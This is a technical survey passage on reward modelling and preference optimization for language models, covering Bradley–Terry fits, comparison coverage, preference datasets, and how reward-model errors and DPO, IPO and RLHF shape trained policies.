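At every step two groups gain a little and one loses a lot. Each person has one vote per comparison, so the new option wins narrowly even though average utility falls. An analyst who compares only neighbouring options gets scores that rise from option 1 to option 4, and the model predicts that 58% prefer option 4 to option 1, when in fact 56% prefer option 1. If judges compared all six pairs equally often, the model would reverse this order exactly and rank option 1 first. In longer sequences the average utility of the last option falls towards zero.

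Real comparisons often have some of this structure. Gölz and colleagues note with concern that Chatbot Arena deliberately shows new and highly ranked language models more often. They have not shown that this has changed the site's ranking, and they leave the size of any effect an open question.

The loss is limited when the two options in each comparison are drawn independently from one fixed distribution. If people would choose their least favourite option over their favourite only 1% of the time (β of about 4.6), the highest-scoring option has at least 18% of the best possible average utility. No method can guarantee more than 43% when each person makes only one comparison and there are many options.

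Even when the compared options are drawn independently, the resulting ranking can still mislead if the draws rarely include the options available in the final choice. Gölz and colleagues illustrate this with three responses a, b and c, where c appears in nearly all comparisons. Suppose β is 5, 3% of people value b at 1 and the others at 0, and 97% value c at 1, a at 0.2 and b at 0. Because a and b are rarely compared with each other, the fit ranks them mainly by their results against c. It puts b above a, since b wins 3.6% of its comparisons with c and a wins 3.2%. Yet a would win 71% of comparisons with b, and its average utility is six times as high. This error does no harm as long as c can be chosen. But if the reference policy almost never produces c, a limit on how far training can move the policy from the reference rules out c. That leaves a choice between a and b, and training shifts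 the policy to b.

Nash learning from human feedback avoids depending on how often each pair is compared by using only the win rate within each pair. It looks for a mixture of responses that no other permitted mixture would beat in more than half of comparisons. Gölz and colleagues show that it achieves the 1/2.34 guarantee whichever pairs judges compare most, provided that every pair appears often enough to estimate its win rate. In the example with the political response, it chooses A under every such design. However, it needs a separate win rate for every pair, which the Bradley–Terry model does not.

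### Duplicated options

Even if judges compare all pairs equally often, the winner can depend on which options are included. Suppose two rewordings of B are added to A, B and C, all so alike that people split evenly between any two versions of B. A still wins 60% of its comparisons. Each version of B now wins 40% against A, 50% against each of the other two versions and 95% against C, an average of 58.75%, so A takes first place. With only one rewording, B and its copy would have stayed ahead at 61.7%. Adding copies of C would instead have raised B's average, because B beats C 95% of the time.

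In *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) study such near-copies, which they call approximate clones. Language models tend to produce them, since several responses to a prompt often differ by a few words. Procaccia and colleagues show that adding a clone can substantially change the scores from the standard fit. They propose a fit that gives less weight to options that closely resemble others, and prove that it is robust to approximate clones. Counting each of the three versions of B as a third of an option restores the original scores, so B wins again. In a case study with one prompt and language models as judges, clones changed the standard scores much more than the weighted ones. The analyst has to decide how to measure similarity, for instance by the distance between numerical representations of the texts, and a poor measure would give the wrong weights.

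### Near-certain preferences

The model's predictions for pairs that judges did not compare can also be fragile. Suppose 99% of people prefer D to E, and only 2% prefer E to F. The odds that D beats F are then 99 × 2/98, or about 2 to 1, a predicted preference of 67%. Xu and Kankanhalli (2025), in *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment*, consider what happens if training gets the 99% slightly wrong. At 98.01% the prediction for D against F falls to 50%, and at 99.99% it rises to 99.5%. (They print 96% for the last case, but their formula gives 99.5%.)

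Near 99%, each percentage-point change in the first preference shifts the prediction by about 22 points. Xu and Kankanhalli show that under the Bradley–Terry model, a change can grow more than tenfold this way only if the other preference in the chain is more lopsided than about 91:9. They also prove that for any chosen factor, however large, every smooth model based on score differences has regions where a change grows by more than that factor.

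Small errors in the data can therefore have large effects. If judges truly prefer D to E 99.99% of the time but click the wrong button once in a hundred comparisons, D will win only about 99% of its recorded comparisons with E, and the predicted preference for D over F will drop from 99.5% to 67%. Collecting more comparisons of the same kind will not correct this, but comparing D with F directly will if those comparisons carry enough weight in the fit.

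### Averaging as an aim

The Borda winner may still be the right choice. If 95% prefer B to C in both political camps, only 3% of people rank B last, while 40% rank A last, so a developer who wants one response for everybody could reasonably choose B. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that average win rates give less weight to extreme likes and dislikes than average utilities do, which hurts the students who need the grants. But they also warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

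This is a good defence of averaging, but it does not justify whatever average a haphazard dataset happens to contain. A win rate is an average over opponents, so someone has to decide which options count as opponents and how much weight each one gets, including how to treat near-copies. The pairs then have to be sampled to match that decision. If judges' pairs are independent draws from the chosen mix, every option faces the same opponents in the same proportions, and the fitted order follows the intended average. Developers who let annotators or a ranking algorithm pick the pairs lose this property. It also matters which judges compare which pairs, since A would beat B every time if only A's supporters compared them.

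Sampling from the reference policy is a natural way to make the mix resemble the responses that the policy will choose between. This removes the mismatch in the example with a, b and c, but Gölz and colleagues leave open how much average utility RLHF can still lose in that case.

Weighting can correct for uneven comparison counts in data that has already been collected. Suppose judges compared A with B and A with C 10,000 times each, but B with C only 100 times. The unweighted fit ranks A first. If the analyst counts each comparison of B with C a hundred times, the scores return to roughly what they were when all pairs were compared equally often, with B first. A hundred comparisons are enough here because B's observed share against C would have to fall from 95% to 80% before A's score matched B's. Weighting cannot help with a pair that judges never compared. If the Bradley–Terry model is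 true, weighting only adds random error, so the analyst has to judge whether that loss of precision is a smaller risk than a wrong model.

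## Language-model data, where most responses are compared once

Most responses in language-model training data appear in only one comparison, so a reward model's score for a response depends almost entirely on comparisons of other responses.

### Three datasets

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic collected the helpfulness and harmlessness judgements mentioned earlier, now known as the HH-RLHF dataset. A crowdworker chats with a language model and sees two possible responses at each turn. The worker picks the more helpful one (or the more harmful one, when the task is to provoke bad behaviour), and the conversation continues from that response. A conversation yields about four comparisons, each with its own prompt, because the prompt is the whole conversation up to that point.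 The dataset contains about 162,000 comparisons.

One worker's choice is weak evidence of which response in a pair is more popular. Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowdworkers only about 63% of the time. If everyone picks the more popular response in a pair with the same probability p, two people agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², which is 0.63 when p is about 0.75. Under that assumption, a single worker picks the less popular response in about a quarter of the pairs.

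*UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4 instead of human judges. For each of 63,967 prompts, four language models drawn at random from a pool of 17 each wrote a response. GPT-4 read the four responses together and scored each from 1 to 5 on four criteria. These scores yield 340,025 pairs out of a possible 383,802 (six per prompt), probably because some responses tied. Each response can appear in three comparisons, but these are not independent judgements, because all six pairs for a prompt come from one set of scores. The results are therefore never circular, and the top-scoring response never loses.

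In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) assembled a much larger collection, SynPref-40M, from more than 40 public sources. It has 40 million pairs, and they kept 26 million after checking. People verified a small part. For other pairs, several language models voted, often repeatedly, and the votes were merged into one label. Voting removes some of the noise in a single model's answers, but it does not compare either response with any others.

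| | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback | SynPref-40M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs | about 162,000 | 340,025 | 40 million (26 million kept) |
| Responses per prompt | 2 | 4 | varies with the source |
| Comparisons per response | 1 | up to 3 | varies with the source |
| Judge | one crowdworker | GPT-4 | people, language models and a reward model |

If every response in HH-RLHF had its own score, the comparison graph would consist of 162,000 separate pairs. Connecting all 324,000 responses would take at least 323,999 comparisons, about twice as many as there are. Finding only the best response to each prompt doesn't require connections across prompts, but within each prompt one response has won its only comparison and the other has lost it, so maximum likelihood sets their scores infinitely far apart. UltraFeedback has larger groups, but every group still contains an unbeaten response.

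Sun, Shen and Ton (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment*, describe N/2 comparisons for N responses as typical. Estimating a separate score for each response would take far more, on the order of N log N. These scores would also be useless for responses that the policy writes after training, since no judge has compared them with anything.

### What shared features make possible

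A reward model avoids these problems by computing scores from features that many responses share. The simplest version is linear:

score of response y to prompt x = θᵀφ(x, y),

where φ(x, y) is a list of d features and θ is a list of weights, one per feature. In a language model the features can be the numbers that the network computes just before its last layer. The data now have to determine d weights, however many responses there are.

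What a comparison contributes depends on how the two responses differ. Write zᵢ for the difference between their features in comparison i. The covariance of feature differences over n comparisons is

Σ = (1/n) Σᵢ zᵢzᵢᵀ.

Each diagonal entry is the mean squared difference in one feature. Zhu and colleagues prove in their 2023 paper that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the maximum likelihood weights θ̂ satisfy

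√[(θ̂ − θ)ᵀ(Σ + λI)(θ̂ − θ)] ≤ C √[(d + log(1/δ))/n + λB²].

B is a limit on the size of the weights, C depends on the range of the scores, and λ is a small positive number that keeps the matrix invertible. If Σ is already invertible, λ can be zero. With λ at zero, the left side is the root-mean-square error in the score differences of the training pairs, and it shrinks in proportion to √(d/n).

For a new pair with feature difference z, the error in the predicted score difference is at most the right side multiplied by

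√[zᵀ(Σ + λI)⁻¹z].

This factor measures coverage. Apart from its scale, it is the earlier last-layer uncertainty formula applied to the difference between two responses. If each option has its own feature, nΣ is the Laplacian of the comparison graph, and the square of the factor is n times the effective resistance.

Suppose a linear reward model with 1,000 features is fitted to 160,000 comparisons between evenly matched responses. The variance of the estimated score difference, averaged over the training pairs, is about 4 × 1,000/160,000, or 0.025, which gives a standard error of about 0.16. If each response instead had its own separate score, the estimated score of a response compared once would have a standard error of at least 2.

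### When compared responses never differ in accuracy

The average over training pairs can look excellent while a weight that matters for the final choice remains unknown. Suppose responses have two features, length in hundreds of words and accuracy, which is 1 for a correct response and 0 for an incorrect one. The score is

a × length + b × accuracy.

Judges make 10,000 comparisons. In each one, one response is 100 words longer than the other, but either both are correct because the prompt was easy or both are incorrect because it was hard. Judges prefer the longer response 62% of the time.

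The estimate of a is log(62/38), or 0.49, with a standard error of 0.02. The weight b cancels in every comparison, so all values of b fit the data equally well. The matrix Σ has a 1 for length and zeros elsewhere, including for accuracy.

The reward model must then score a correct response of 100 words and an incorrect one of 300 words. The correct response's score minus the incorrect one's is b − 0.98, so judges would prefer the correct response 74% of the time if b is 2, but only 27% of the time if b is 0. Because no comparison pushes the estimate of b in either direction, a penalty on squared weights sets it to exactly 0, and step-by-step training that starts from 0 leaves it there. The incorrect response then gets the higher score. The bound on the error reflects the same problem. For a pair that differs only in accuracy, it never falls below a multiple of B, the limit on the weights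 that the analyst assumed before seeing any data.

Ordinary checks would miss the problem. Half of the responses in the dataset may be correct, so accuracy seems well represented. On new pairs of the same kind, the model picks the preferred response 62% of the time. This is the best possible result, and it is the same for every value of b.

A few comparisons between responses that differ only in accuracy would greatly improve the estimate of b. If 100 of the 10,000 pairs were of this kind, b would have a standard error of about 0.2 if it is close to 0 and 0.3 if it is 2. Pairs in which accuracy and length always change together can't separate the two effects. For example, if the correct response is always 100 words longer, the data determine a + b but not b − 2a, which is needed to choose between a short correct response and a long incorrect one.

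Cui and colleagues tried to prevent such a link between style and quality in UltraFeedback by including models of different sizes from the same series, so that a series' typical style would appear in both good and bad responses.

Sharing weights across prompts also assumes that readers value each feature equally on every prompt. With a single weight for length, for example, the model assumes that another hundred words are worth as much in the answer to a yes-or-no question as in an essay. The analyst can drop this assumption by giving length a separate weight for each kind of prompt, but must then estimate each weight from comparisons on that kind of prompt alone.

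### Convergence for neural networks

Sun and colleagues extend the theory from linear scores to neural networks. They assume that a fixed, known embedding turns each prompt and response into d numbers, that the true score is a smooth function of those numbers, and that training comes close to the best possible fit. Under these assumptions, the average misfit between true and predicted preferences shrinks to zero as the number of comparisons n grows, even if no response appears twice.

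The rate can be extremely slow. In the theorem's least favourable case, and ignoring logarithms, the bound shrinks in proportion to

n^(−s/(s + d)),

where s measures how smooth the true score is. With s = 2 and d = 10, halving the bound takes 64 times as much data. With d = 100 it takes about two quadrillion times as much, and real embeddings often have thousands of dimensions. The theorem therefore shows that sparse comparisons are no obstacle in principle, but it can't explain why reward models work with 100,000 pairs. One possible reason is that, as Zhu and colleagues suggest, meaningful prompts and responses occupy only a small, low-dimensional part of the feature space.

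The misfit in the theorem is also an average over pairs drawn in the same way as the training pairs, so it is a poor guide to the misfit on kinds of response that are rare in the training data.

### Whether the order is enough

Sun and colleagues also argue that a reward model only has to put responses in the right order, a property they call order consistency. It doesn't need to predict preference probabilities, because any increasing transformation of the true score ranks the same response highest. This permits a simpler method than the Bradley–Terry model. An ordinary classifier learns to predict from a single response whether that response won its comparison, and the classifier's output is used as the score.

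This argument works for best-of-N selection, which uses only the order of the scores. It is less convincing for reinforcement learning with a penalty, where the ideal policy weights each response by exp(score/β). Doubling all scores keeps their order but changes the policy in the same way as halving β. The classifier also has a weakness, since a response's chance of winning depends on its opponent.

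They compared the methods in more than 12,000 experiments with six language models and prompts from HH-RLHF. They used existing reward models instead of human judges, which let them control the share of wrong labels. For each test prompt, the newly trained reward model picked the best of 500 responses, and the simulated judge scored the pick. The classifiers usually did better than the Bradley–Terry models, and their advantage grew as labels became noisier. The Bradley–Terry models did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong, but human labels are probably noisier than that, given the agreement rate in HH-RLHF.

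### Comparing responses to different prompts

When scores depend on shared features, the mathematics does not require the two responses in a comparison to answer the same prompt. Sun and colleagues tested pairs of responses drawn at random from different prompts, with 40,000 comparisons in the main experiment. Reward models trained on these pairs picked better responses than models trained on pairs from the same prompt.

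To find out why, they generated ten responses per prompt. When they paired the two middle-ranked responses, same-prompt training often failed to produce a useful reward model, and pairing across prompts helped substantially. When they paired the best response with the worst, most of the advantage of cross-prompt pairing disappeared. Randomly chosen responses to the same prompt had score gaps almost as small as those of the middle-ranked pairs. In terms of coverage, two responses from the same language model to one prompt often differ too little to reveal much about any feature, while responses to different prompts differ more.

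It is unclear whether this would work with people. A reward model can score an explanation of the tides and a love poem on one scale, but a person may find it hard to say which is the better response. The simulated judges' scale is also questionable, because same-prompt comparisons do not determine how scores compare across prompts. If the judges were trained on such comparisons, as is usual, their cross-prompt labels were extrapolations. The experiment shows that the new reward models could learn those labels and benefit from them, but it does not show that people would give the same labels.

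### The connectivity degree

Pukdee and colleagues generalise the spectral gap to reward models with shared features. Their connectivity degree asks whether two scoring functions, f and g, could agree on the training pairs and still disagree on the responses that matter. It is the smallest value, over all f and g that the reward model could represent, of

mean squared difference between f's and g's score gaps on the training pairs / variance of f − g over test responses to the same prompt.

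The connectivity degree is equivalent to the spectral gap when each option has a separate score, and it is the smallest eigenvalue of a covariance matrix when the reward is linear. In the example with length and accuracy it is 0, because functions with different values of b agree on every training pair. With the 100 added pairs, the numerator is 0.01 for two functions that differ by 1 in b. If half of the test responses to each prompt are correct, the denominator is 0.25, so the connectivity degree is at most 0.04.

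An estimated order is right whenever the error in the score difference is smaller than the true gap, which Pukdee and colleagues call the margin. This leads to their bound. For any threshold k, the share of test pairs in the right order is at least

share of test pairs with a true gap of at least k − constant × complexity / (k² × connectivity degree),

where the complexity term grows with the flexibility of the reward model and shrinks with more data.

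They tested the two factors on artificial data with 16 prompts and 16 responses, where a small neural network defined the true scores. To vary the margin, they spaced the scores evenly without changing their order. This raised accuracy considerably with few comparisons and made less difference with many.

The researchers varied connectivity by changing how often the rejected responses were good or bad. When almost all of them were very good, or almost all very bad, connectivity was low and accuracy was reliably poor. High connectivity, however, did not guarantee high accuracy. This asymmetry makes sense because the measure describes the worst case. Low connectivity means that the data can't distinguish some pair of scoring functions, but the true function may not be in that pair.

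In a third test, choosing the rejected responses to maximise connectivity improved accuracy when the margins were large. It did not help when they were small, because judges' choices were then close to random.

### Four real datasets

Pukdee and colleagues also calculated both quantities for real data. They took 10,000 pairs from each of four datasets and trained a linear reward model on each sample, using features from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open language model. They tested all four reward models on the same UltraFeedback pairs, which a Skywork reward model had relabelled.

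| Training data | Margin | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

PKU-SafeRLHF focuses on harmful and harmless responses. SHP contains comments written by people. According to *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024), SHP treats one comment as preferred to another if it received more votes without having been visible for longer.

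Pukdee and colleagues conclude that good accuracy needs both large margins and good connectivity. SHP has the smallest margins but gives better accuracy than the two safety-oriented datasets, which have much lower connectivity with the general-purpose test pairs. UltraFeedback has lower connectivity than SHP but larger margins.

With only four datasets, it is hard to separate the effect of connectivity from that of margin. PKU-SafeRLHF has about a quarter of HH-RLHF's connectivity and a slightly smaller margin, yet its accuracy is slightly higher. The best training set also comes from the same source as the test set, with the same kinds of prompts and the same pool of models writing the responses, so its lead may reflect similarities that connectivity and margin don't measure. The accuracy in the table is agreement with another reward model, which may differ from agreement with people.

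Even so, the table gives an idea of how much shared features can help. A reward model trained on 10,000 pairs of forum comments, which included no responses from the test set, ordered 78% of the test pairs the same way the Skywork model did.

### Pairs built from the best of N

Developers often build preference pairs by generating N responses to a prompt and using the best as the preferred response. The rejected response is either the worst or a random one of the rest. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) shows that raising N increases the margins but lowers connectivity.

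Their analysis is clearest if the rejected response is a fresh random sample. The fitted score of a response, with unlimited data, is then

log(probability of being the best of N / probability of being a single random sample),

plus a constant for each prompt. These scores have the same order as the true ones. Suppose there are ten equally likely responses to a prompt. The table shows what happens to the fifth- and sixth-best of them as N rises.

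| N | Fitted gap between fifth- and sixth-best | Share of pairs that compare these two | Share of pairs that include the best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.20 | 2.2% | 28% |
| 8 | 1.38 | 0.18% | 62% |
| 32 | 5.83 | 1 in 113 million | 97% |

When N is 8, the gap is easy to detect once the two responses are compared, but they rarely are. As N grows further, the comparison graph approaches a star with the best response at its centre. If the rejected response is instead the worst of N fresh samples, the graph approaches a single link between the best and worst responses, and the data contain almost no comparisons of the responses in between.

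In the versions that developers use, both responses come from the same N samples, so the preferred one is better every time. If each response had its own score, the estimates would be infinite, as explained earlier for unbeaten options. The limits on what a reward model can represent keep the estimates finite, and as N grows, the fitted scores approach those of the simpler versions.

Pukdee and colleagues recommend a large N when labels are scarce and a small N when labels are cheap. Their results on artificial data, which used fresh random samples as the rejected responses, supported both recommendations. With few pairs, a larger N gave higher accuracy. From 8,192 pairs onwards, N = 2 did at least as well, and with 131,072 pairs its accuracy was up to 10 percentage points higher than that of N = 8.

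On UltraFeedback prompts, larger N helped when there were few pairs. Its advantage faded as pairs were added, but small N never overtook it. Matching the accuracy of 2,048 pairs built with N = 16 took 8,192 pairs built with N = 2, which is four times as many labels but half as many generated responses. Pukdee and colleagues suggest that connectivity may matter less on this data because the test pairs do not cover all responses evenly. Measured connectivity did fall as N grew, so the trade-off may be real but too small to affect accuracy in this range.

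The fitted gap between two responses also grows with the share of generated responses that fall between them in quality, so developers can change the gap by changing what they generate. For safety data, Pukdee and colleagues raised accuracy by including more low-scoring responses, which put more mediocre responses between the harmful and the acceptable ones. Adding more high-scoring responses lowered accuracy substantially. The best mix depends on which distinctions the reward model will need to make.

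### Errors outside the training data

Cui and colleagues' results show the strength and limits of extrapolation. They trained one reward model on UltraFeedback alone and another on UltraFeedback plus three other datasets, then tested both on human judgements from four sources.

| Test data | Trained on UltraFeedback alone | Trained on the mixture | Test source in the mixture? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Helpful | 66.7% | 71.0% | yes |
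| OpenAI summaries | 66.8% | 74.0% | yes |
| SHP | 68.4% | 73.7% | yes |
| OpenAI WebGPT | 65.1% | 65.2% | no |

The first reward model predicted people's judgements far better than chance, although GPT-4 had supplied all its labels. The added data raised accuracy by 4 to 7 points on the sources it came from, but by almost nothing on WebGPT. Cui and colleagues take the WebGPT result as evidence that UltraFeedback transfers well. The result also suggests that more comparisons help little with kinds of response they don't cover.

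A more recent survey, *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), reports similar gaps. In one experiment, a reward model's accuracy fell from 72.3% to 65.7% when random words replaced some of the words in the responses. Part of that drop may be legitimate, since a wrong word can make a good response worse. Translating the prompts into other languages reduced accuracy to 70.3%. The survey also reports that DPO's implicit scores lose up to 7% in accuracy on responses from a different language model and generalise less well than separate reward models.

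A good result on one test does not rule out such errors. Liu and colleagues evaluated 31 open reward models and found that raising accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test, from about 80% to above 90% did not consistently improve results on other tests. For example, an older and a newer Skywork reward model, each with 8 billion parameters, score 93.1% and 93.7% on RewardBench but average 65% and 77% on six other tests.

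Liu and colleagues attribute the newer model's gains to the amount and quality of its data. In the first stage of data collection, they looked for pairs similar to those the current reward model got wrong, which adds comparisons where its predictions are weakest. In the second stage, they kept a pair without relabelling it if the reward model confidently agreed with the existing label. This saves a lot of work, but when the reward model confidently makes the same error as the original label, the error stays in the data.

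Reward models do make confident errors. Bai and colleagues tested their reward model on pairs of responses written by people, and it scored the better response higher 86% of the time. In its three most confident errors, it scored a polished but misleading response above an honest admission of ignorance. They note that they had trained the model only on text written by language models, so the human-written responses were probably unlike anything in its training data.

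*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) defines the reward-model generalization gap as the difference in prediction quality between the training data and the responses that the optimised policy produces. Those responses will mostly have high scores, and reward models are less reliable on high-scoring responses even when the data are familiar. When Bai and colleagues kept only test pairs in which both responses scored above a threshold, accuracy fell as they raised the threshold. They give three reasons: good responses are harder to tell apart, their scores are closer together, and the training data contain few of them.

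## What happens when a model is trained on thinly covered preferences

When developers train a policy on estimated scores, any response with too high a score becomes more frequent. The increase depends on the size of the error, how often the reference policy produced the response, and β, the strength of the penalty for moving away from the reference policy.

### From a wrong score to a frequent response

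In symbols, the ideal policy introduced earlier gives response y the probability

π(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(score of y / β) / Z,

where π_ref is the reference policy and Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, include a short proof. For any policy, the training objective equals β × (log Z − the Kullback–Leibler divergence of that policy from the ideal one). Z doesn't depend on the policy, and the divergence is zero only when the two policies are the same, so no other policy does better.

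Suppose all responses to a prompt are equally good, but the reward model scores one of them 5 points too high. The reference policy produces this response once in a thousand samples.

| β | Share of the overrated response after training |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1.2% |
| 1 | 13% |
| 0.5 | 96% |
| 0.2 | over 99.9% |

An overrated response makes up more than half of the trained model's output once the error exceeds about β × log(1/π_ref(y)), where β is the strength of the penalty and π_ref(y) is the response's probability under the reference policy. For a response with a reference probability of 0.001, this threshold is 6.9 when β is 1 and 3.5 when β is 0.5. For a response with a probability of one in a million, it is 13.8 when β is 1. The penalty therefore protects well against errors on very rare responses, as long as the errors are moderate and few responses share them. But a language model can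 express the same mistake in many wordings. If ten responses have a reference probability of 0.001 each and the reward model overrates them all by 5, together they make up 60% of the output when β is 1.

The limit is simpler for best-of-N selection, which can make a response at most N times as frequent as before. It returns the overrated response whenever that response is among the N samples, which happens 1.6% of the time with 16 samples and 63% with 1,000.

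The same formula can produce overoptimization. Suppose the reference policy gives an ordinary response 89.9% of the time, a good one 10% of the time and a bad one 0.1% of the time. Their true scores are 0, 1 and −1. The reward model scores the first two correctly but gives the bad response a 4.

| β | Share of the bad response | Average estimated score | Average true score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.1% | 0.10 | 0.10 |
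| 2 | 0.7% | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| 1 | 4.5% | 0.40 | 0.18 |
| 0.7 | 19% | 1.01 | 0.07 |
| 0.5 | 65% | 2.74 | −0.49 |
| 0.2 | nearly 100% | 4.00 | −1.00 |

As the penalty weakens, the estimated score keeps rising, while the true score rises a little and then falls below its starting point. Gao, Schulman and Hilton observed this rise and fall in 2022 when they trained policies against learned reward models. Zhu and colleagues use the formula to trace a similar curve for a small set of options.

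Random error in the estimates does not necessarily lower the average true score. Suppose there are very many responses, their true scores are normally distributed with standard deviation t, and the errors are independent of the true scores and normally distributed with standard deviation s. Compared with the reference policy, the ideal policy then raises the average true score by t²/β and the average estimated score by (t² + s²)/β. The true gain is smaller than the estimated gain, but it is never negative. The average true score falls only if the responses with the highest estimates are worse than those they displace. Uneven coverage can cause this by giving a few bad responses much larger errors than the rest.

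### DPO on a single comparison

In reinforcement learning, the reward model's scores limit how far the policy can move, so finite scores lead to a finite change. DPO's implied scores are scaled log-ratios of the policy's own probabilities, so if two responses have been compared only once, the loss keeps falling as the policy raises the odds of the preferred response over the other. The table shows how much training has to change the odds between the two responses to reach a given predicted preference.

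| Predicted preference for the winner | Change in the odds at β = 1 | Change in the odds at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 73% | 2.7 times | 22,000 times |
| 88% | 7.4 times | 490 million times |
| 99% | 99 times | about 10²⁰ times |
| 100% | unlimited | unlimited |

A larger β reduces the change in the model needed for each level of fit, but a perfect fit still requires an unlimited change. Azar and colleagues conclude that fully fitting DPO to a one-sided result drives the losing response's probability to zero for every β. A few judges can produce a one-sided result even when the wider population is divided. If 80% of people prefer A to B, three randomly chosen judges will all choose A 51% of the time.

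Azar and colleagues tested this with three options, a, b and c, comparing each pair once. Option a beat both others, and b beat c. They trained policies for 18,000 steps at several values of β and repeated each run ten times. DPO always ended up producing only a, however strong the penalty. The same mechanism pushes the probability of an option that never wins towards zero. Azar and colleagues consider this less disruptive than a single option taking over, but much more common in real data, because many responses appear only once and lose.

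If the scores have a finite best fit and nothing restricts the reward model or the policy, DPO and RLHF lead to the same policy. Azar and colleagues prove this even for preferences that do not follow the Bradley–Terry model. In their view, RLHF is more robust in practice because developers regularise the reward model, so it underfits one-sided results and never reaches the infinite scores that a perfect fit would need. DPO lacks this protection, although developers can still stop training early.

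They also propose an alternative, identity preference optimization (IPO), which maximises

average probability of winning − β × (distance from the reference policy).

Because a preference probability can't exceed 1, even a unanimous result has a limited effect under IPO. For each pair, IPO's training loss is smallest when the log-odds of the winner over the loser have changed by 1/(2β) from the reference policy. If the reference policy produces two responses, A and B, equally often and judges always prefer A, IPO gives A a share of 51% at β = 10, 62% at β = 1 and 99.3% at β = 0.1. DPO gives A 100% in all three cases.

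*Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) argues that IPO sets the same target for every pair, which pushes too hard on pairs of nearly equal quality and not hard enough on pairs with a clear winner. Repeated comparisons would largely remove this problem. If a share p of judges prefer A, the best fit for that pair is (2p − 1)/(2β), so a 51:49 split produces only a fiftieth of the change that a unanimous vote would. But with one comparison per pair, as in most language-model data, the target is the full 1/(2β) whichever response wins. Only similar pairs with opposite results can then reduce the change, because they share parameters with that pair.

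### Probability on responses that nobody compared

Suppose the reference policy produces A, B and C equally often, and judges compare only A and B, preferring A 73% of the time. With β at 1, the DPO loss is lowest when the policy produces A 2.7 times as often as B. Because the loss does not depend on how often the policy produces C, it is equally low for a policy that produces A 73% of the time, B 27% and C 0%, and for one that produces A 7.3% of the time, B 2.7% and C 90%.

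Azar and colleagues give this kind of example for IPO and note that infinitely many policies fit equally well. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) states more generally that IPO and DPO control the ratio between the two compared responses without keeping the probability of each response close to its reference value. In RLHF, by contrast, training computes the penalty from responses that the current policy writes, so a policy that writes C 90% of the time is penalized for doing so.

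*The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) gives a counterexample based on this difference. The reference policy produces A and B but never C, and DPO's implied scores for A and B are slightly too low by the same amount. The predicted preference between A and B is still correct, so comparing them doesn't reveal the error. But the probabilities of A and B are too small, and the missing probability goes to C. With an error of 0.1, C gets 9.5% at β = 1 and 63% at β = 0.1. Since C had a reference probability of zero, the trained policy's distance from the reference policy is infinite.

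A real language model gives almost every response some tiny probability, so the distance would be large but finite. The counterexample proves only that such a policy is among those that fit the data well, and training that starts from the reference policy may not reach it.

Shared parameters make a shift towards unseen responses much more likely. Suppose the reference policy writes explanations of 100, 200 and 300 words equally often. Judges compare only the two shorter lengths and prefer 200 words to 100 words 73% of the time. If the model can represent only a constant gain per extra word, the implied scores for the three lengths are 0, 1 and 2. At β = 1, the trained policy writes 100 words 9% of the time, 200 words 24% and 300 words 67%. The 200-word response that judges preferred has fallen from 33% of the output to 24%, and most of the output is now a length no judge has seen. RLHF with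 a reward model of the same form would produce the same result.

If readers do like 300 words best, this extrapolation succeeds. Song and colleagues use a similar argument to explain why DPO often lowers the probability of preferred responses along with that of rejected ones. In their simulation, 100 responses had 16 features, and 10,000 comparisons covered only 50 of the responses, which did not include the best one. Both DPO and reinforcement learning raised the best response's probability while lowering that of the preferred responses in the data. This worked because the simulated scores were linear in the features and the 50 compared responses varied in all 16 of them.

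They then removed the features, so that a comparison gave no information about any other response. With 500 responses and comparisons among only half of them, DPO raised the average probability of the unseen half, although nothing in the data supported this. The result probably depends on details of the training. If each response has its own parameter, the starting policy is uniform and training uses plain gradient steps, each comparison raises one parameter and lowers another by the same amount, so the total probability of the unseen responses can only fall.

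### How much coverage each method needs

Theorists measure how well data cover a policy by the largest ratio

π(y) / μ(y)

over all prompts and responses, where μ(y) is the probability that the data collection produces response y. A ratio of 100 means that the policy produces some response 100 times as often as the data collection did. Song and colleagues assume that the compared responses come from the reference policy, so μ is π_ref.

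Their guarantee for DPO requires this ratio to be at most some constant C for every possible policy. This condition, called global coverage, means the reference policy must produce every response with probability at least 1/C. If the mean squared error of the implied scores on the reference policy's responses is ε, the trained policy falls short of the best achievable objective by at most order C√ε. Their counterexample shows that without global coverage, a small ε gives no such guarantee. They prove a similar negative result for IPO.

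No language model has useful global coverage in this sense. If a response has 100 tokens and the reference policy gives each a 50% chance, the whole response has a probability of about 10⁻³⁰, so C is at least 10³⁰. DPO is workable because responses share features, so the relevant condition is that the compared responses vary in every feature that matters, as in the simulation with 16 features.

Song and colleagues need only a weaker assumption for RLHF. If every estimated score lies between −R and R, the trained policy's distance from the reference policy is at most 2R/β. The data then only have to cover policies within that distance, and the shortfall is at most order C′√ε, where C′ is the largest ratio among those policies. C′ can't exceed C and may be far smaller. Without the limit on scores, an infinite score for one unseen response would again make the distance infinite. Developers usually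 impose such a limit by clipping or rescaling scores during reinforcement learning, whereas DPO's implied scores have no natural limit.

This guarantee also weakens quickly as β falls. With scores between −2.5 and 2.5, the trained policy can't make any response more than exp(5/β) times as frequent as it was before training. That limit is 148 times at β = 1 and about 5 × 10²¹ times at β = 0.1.

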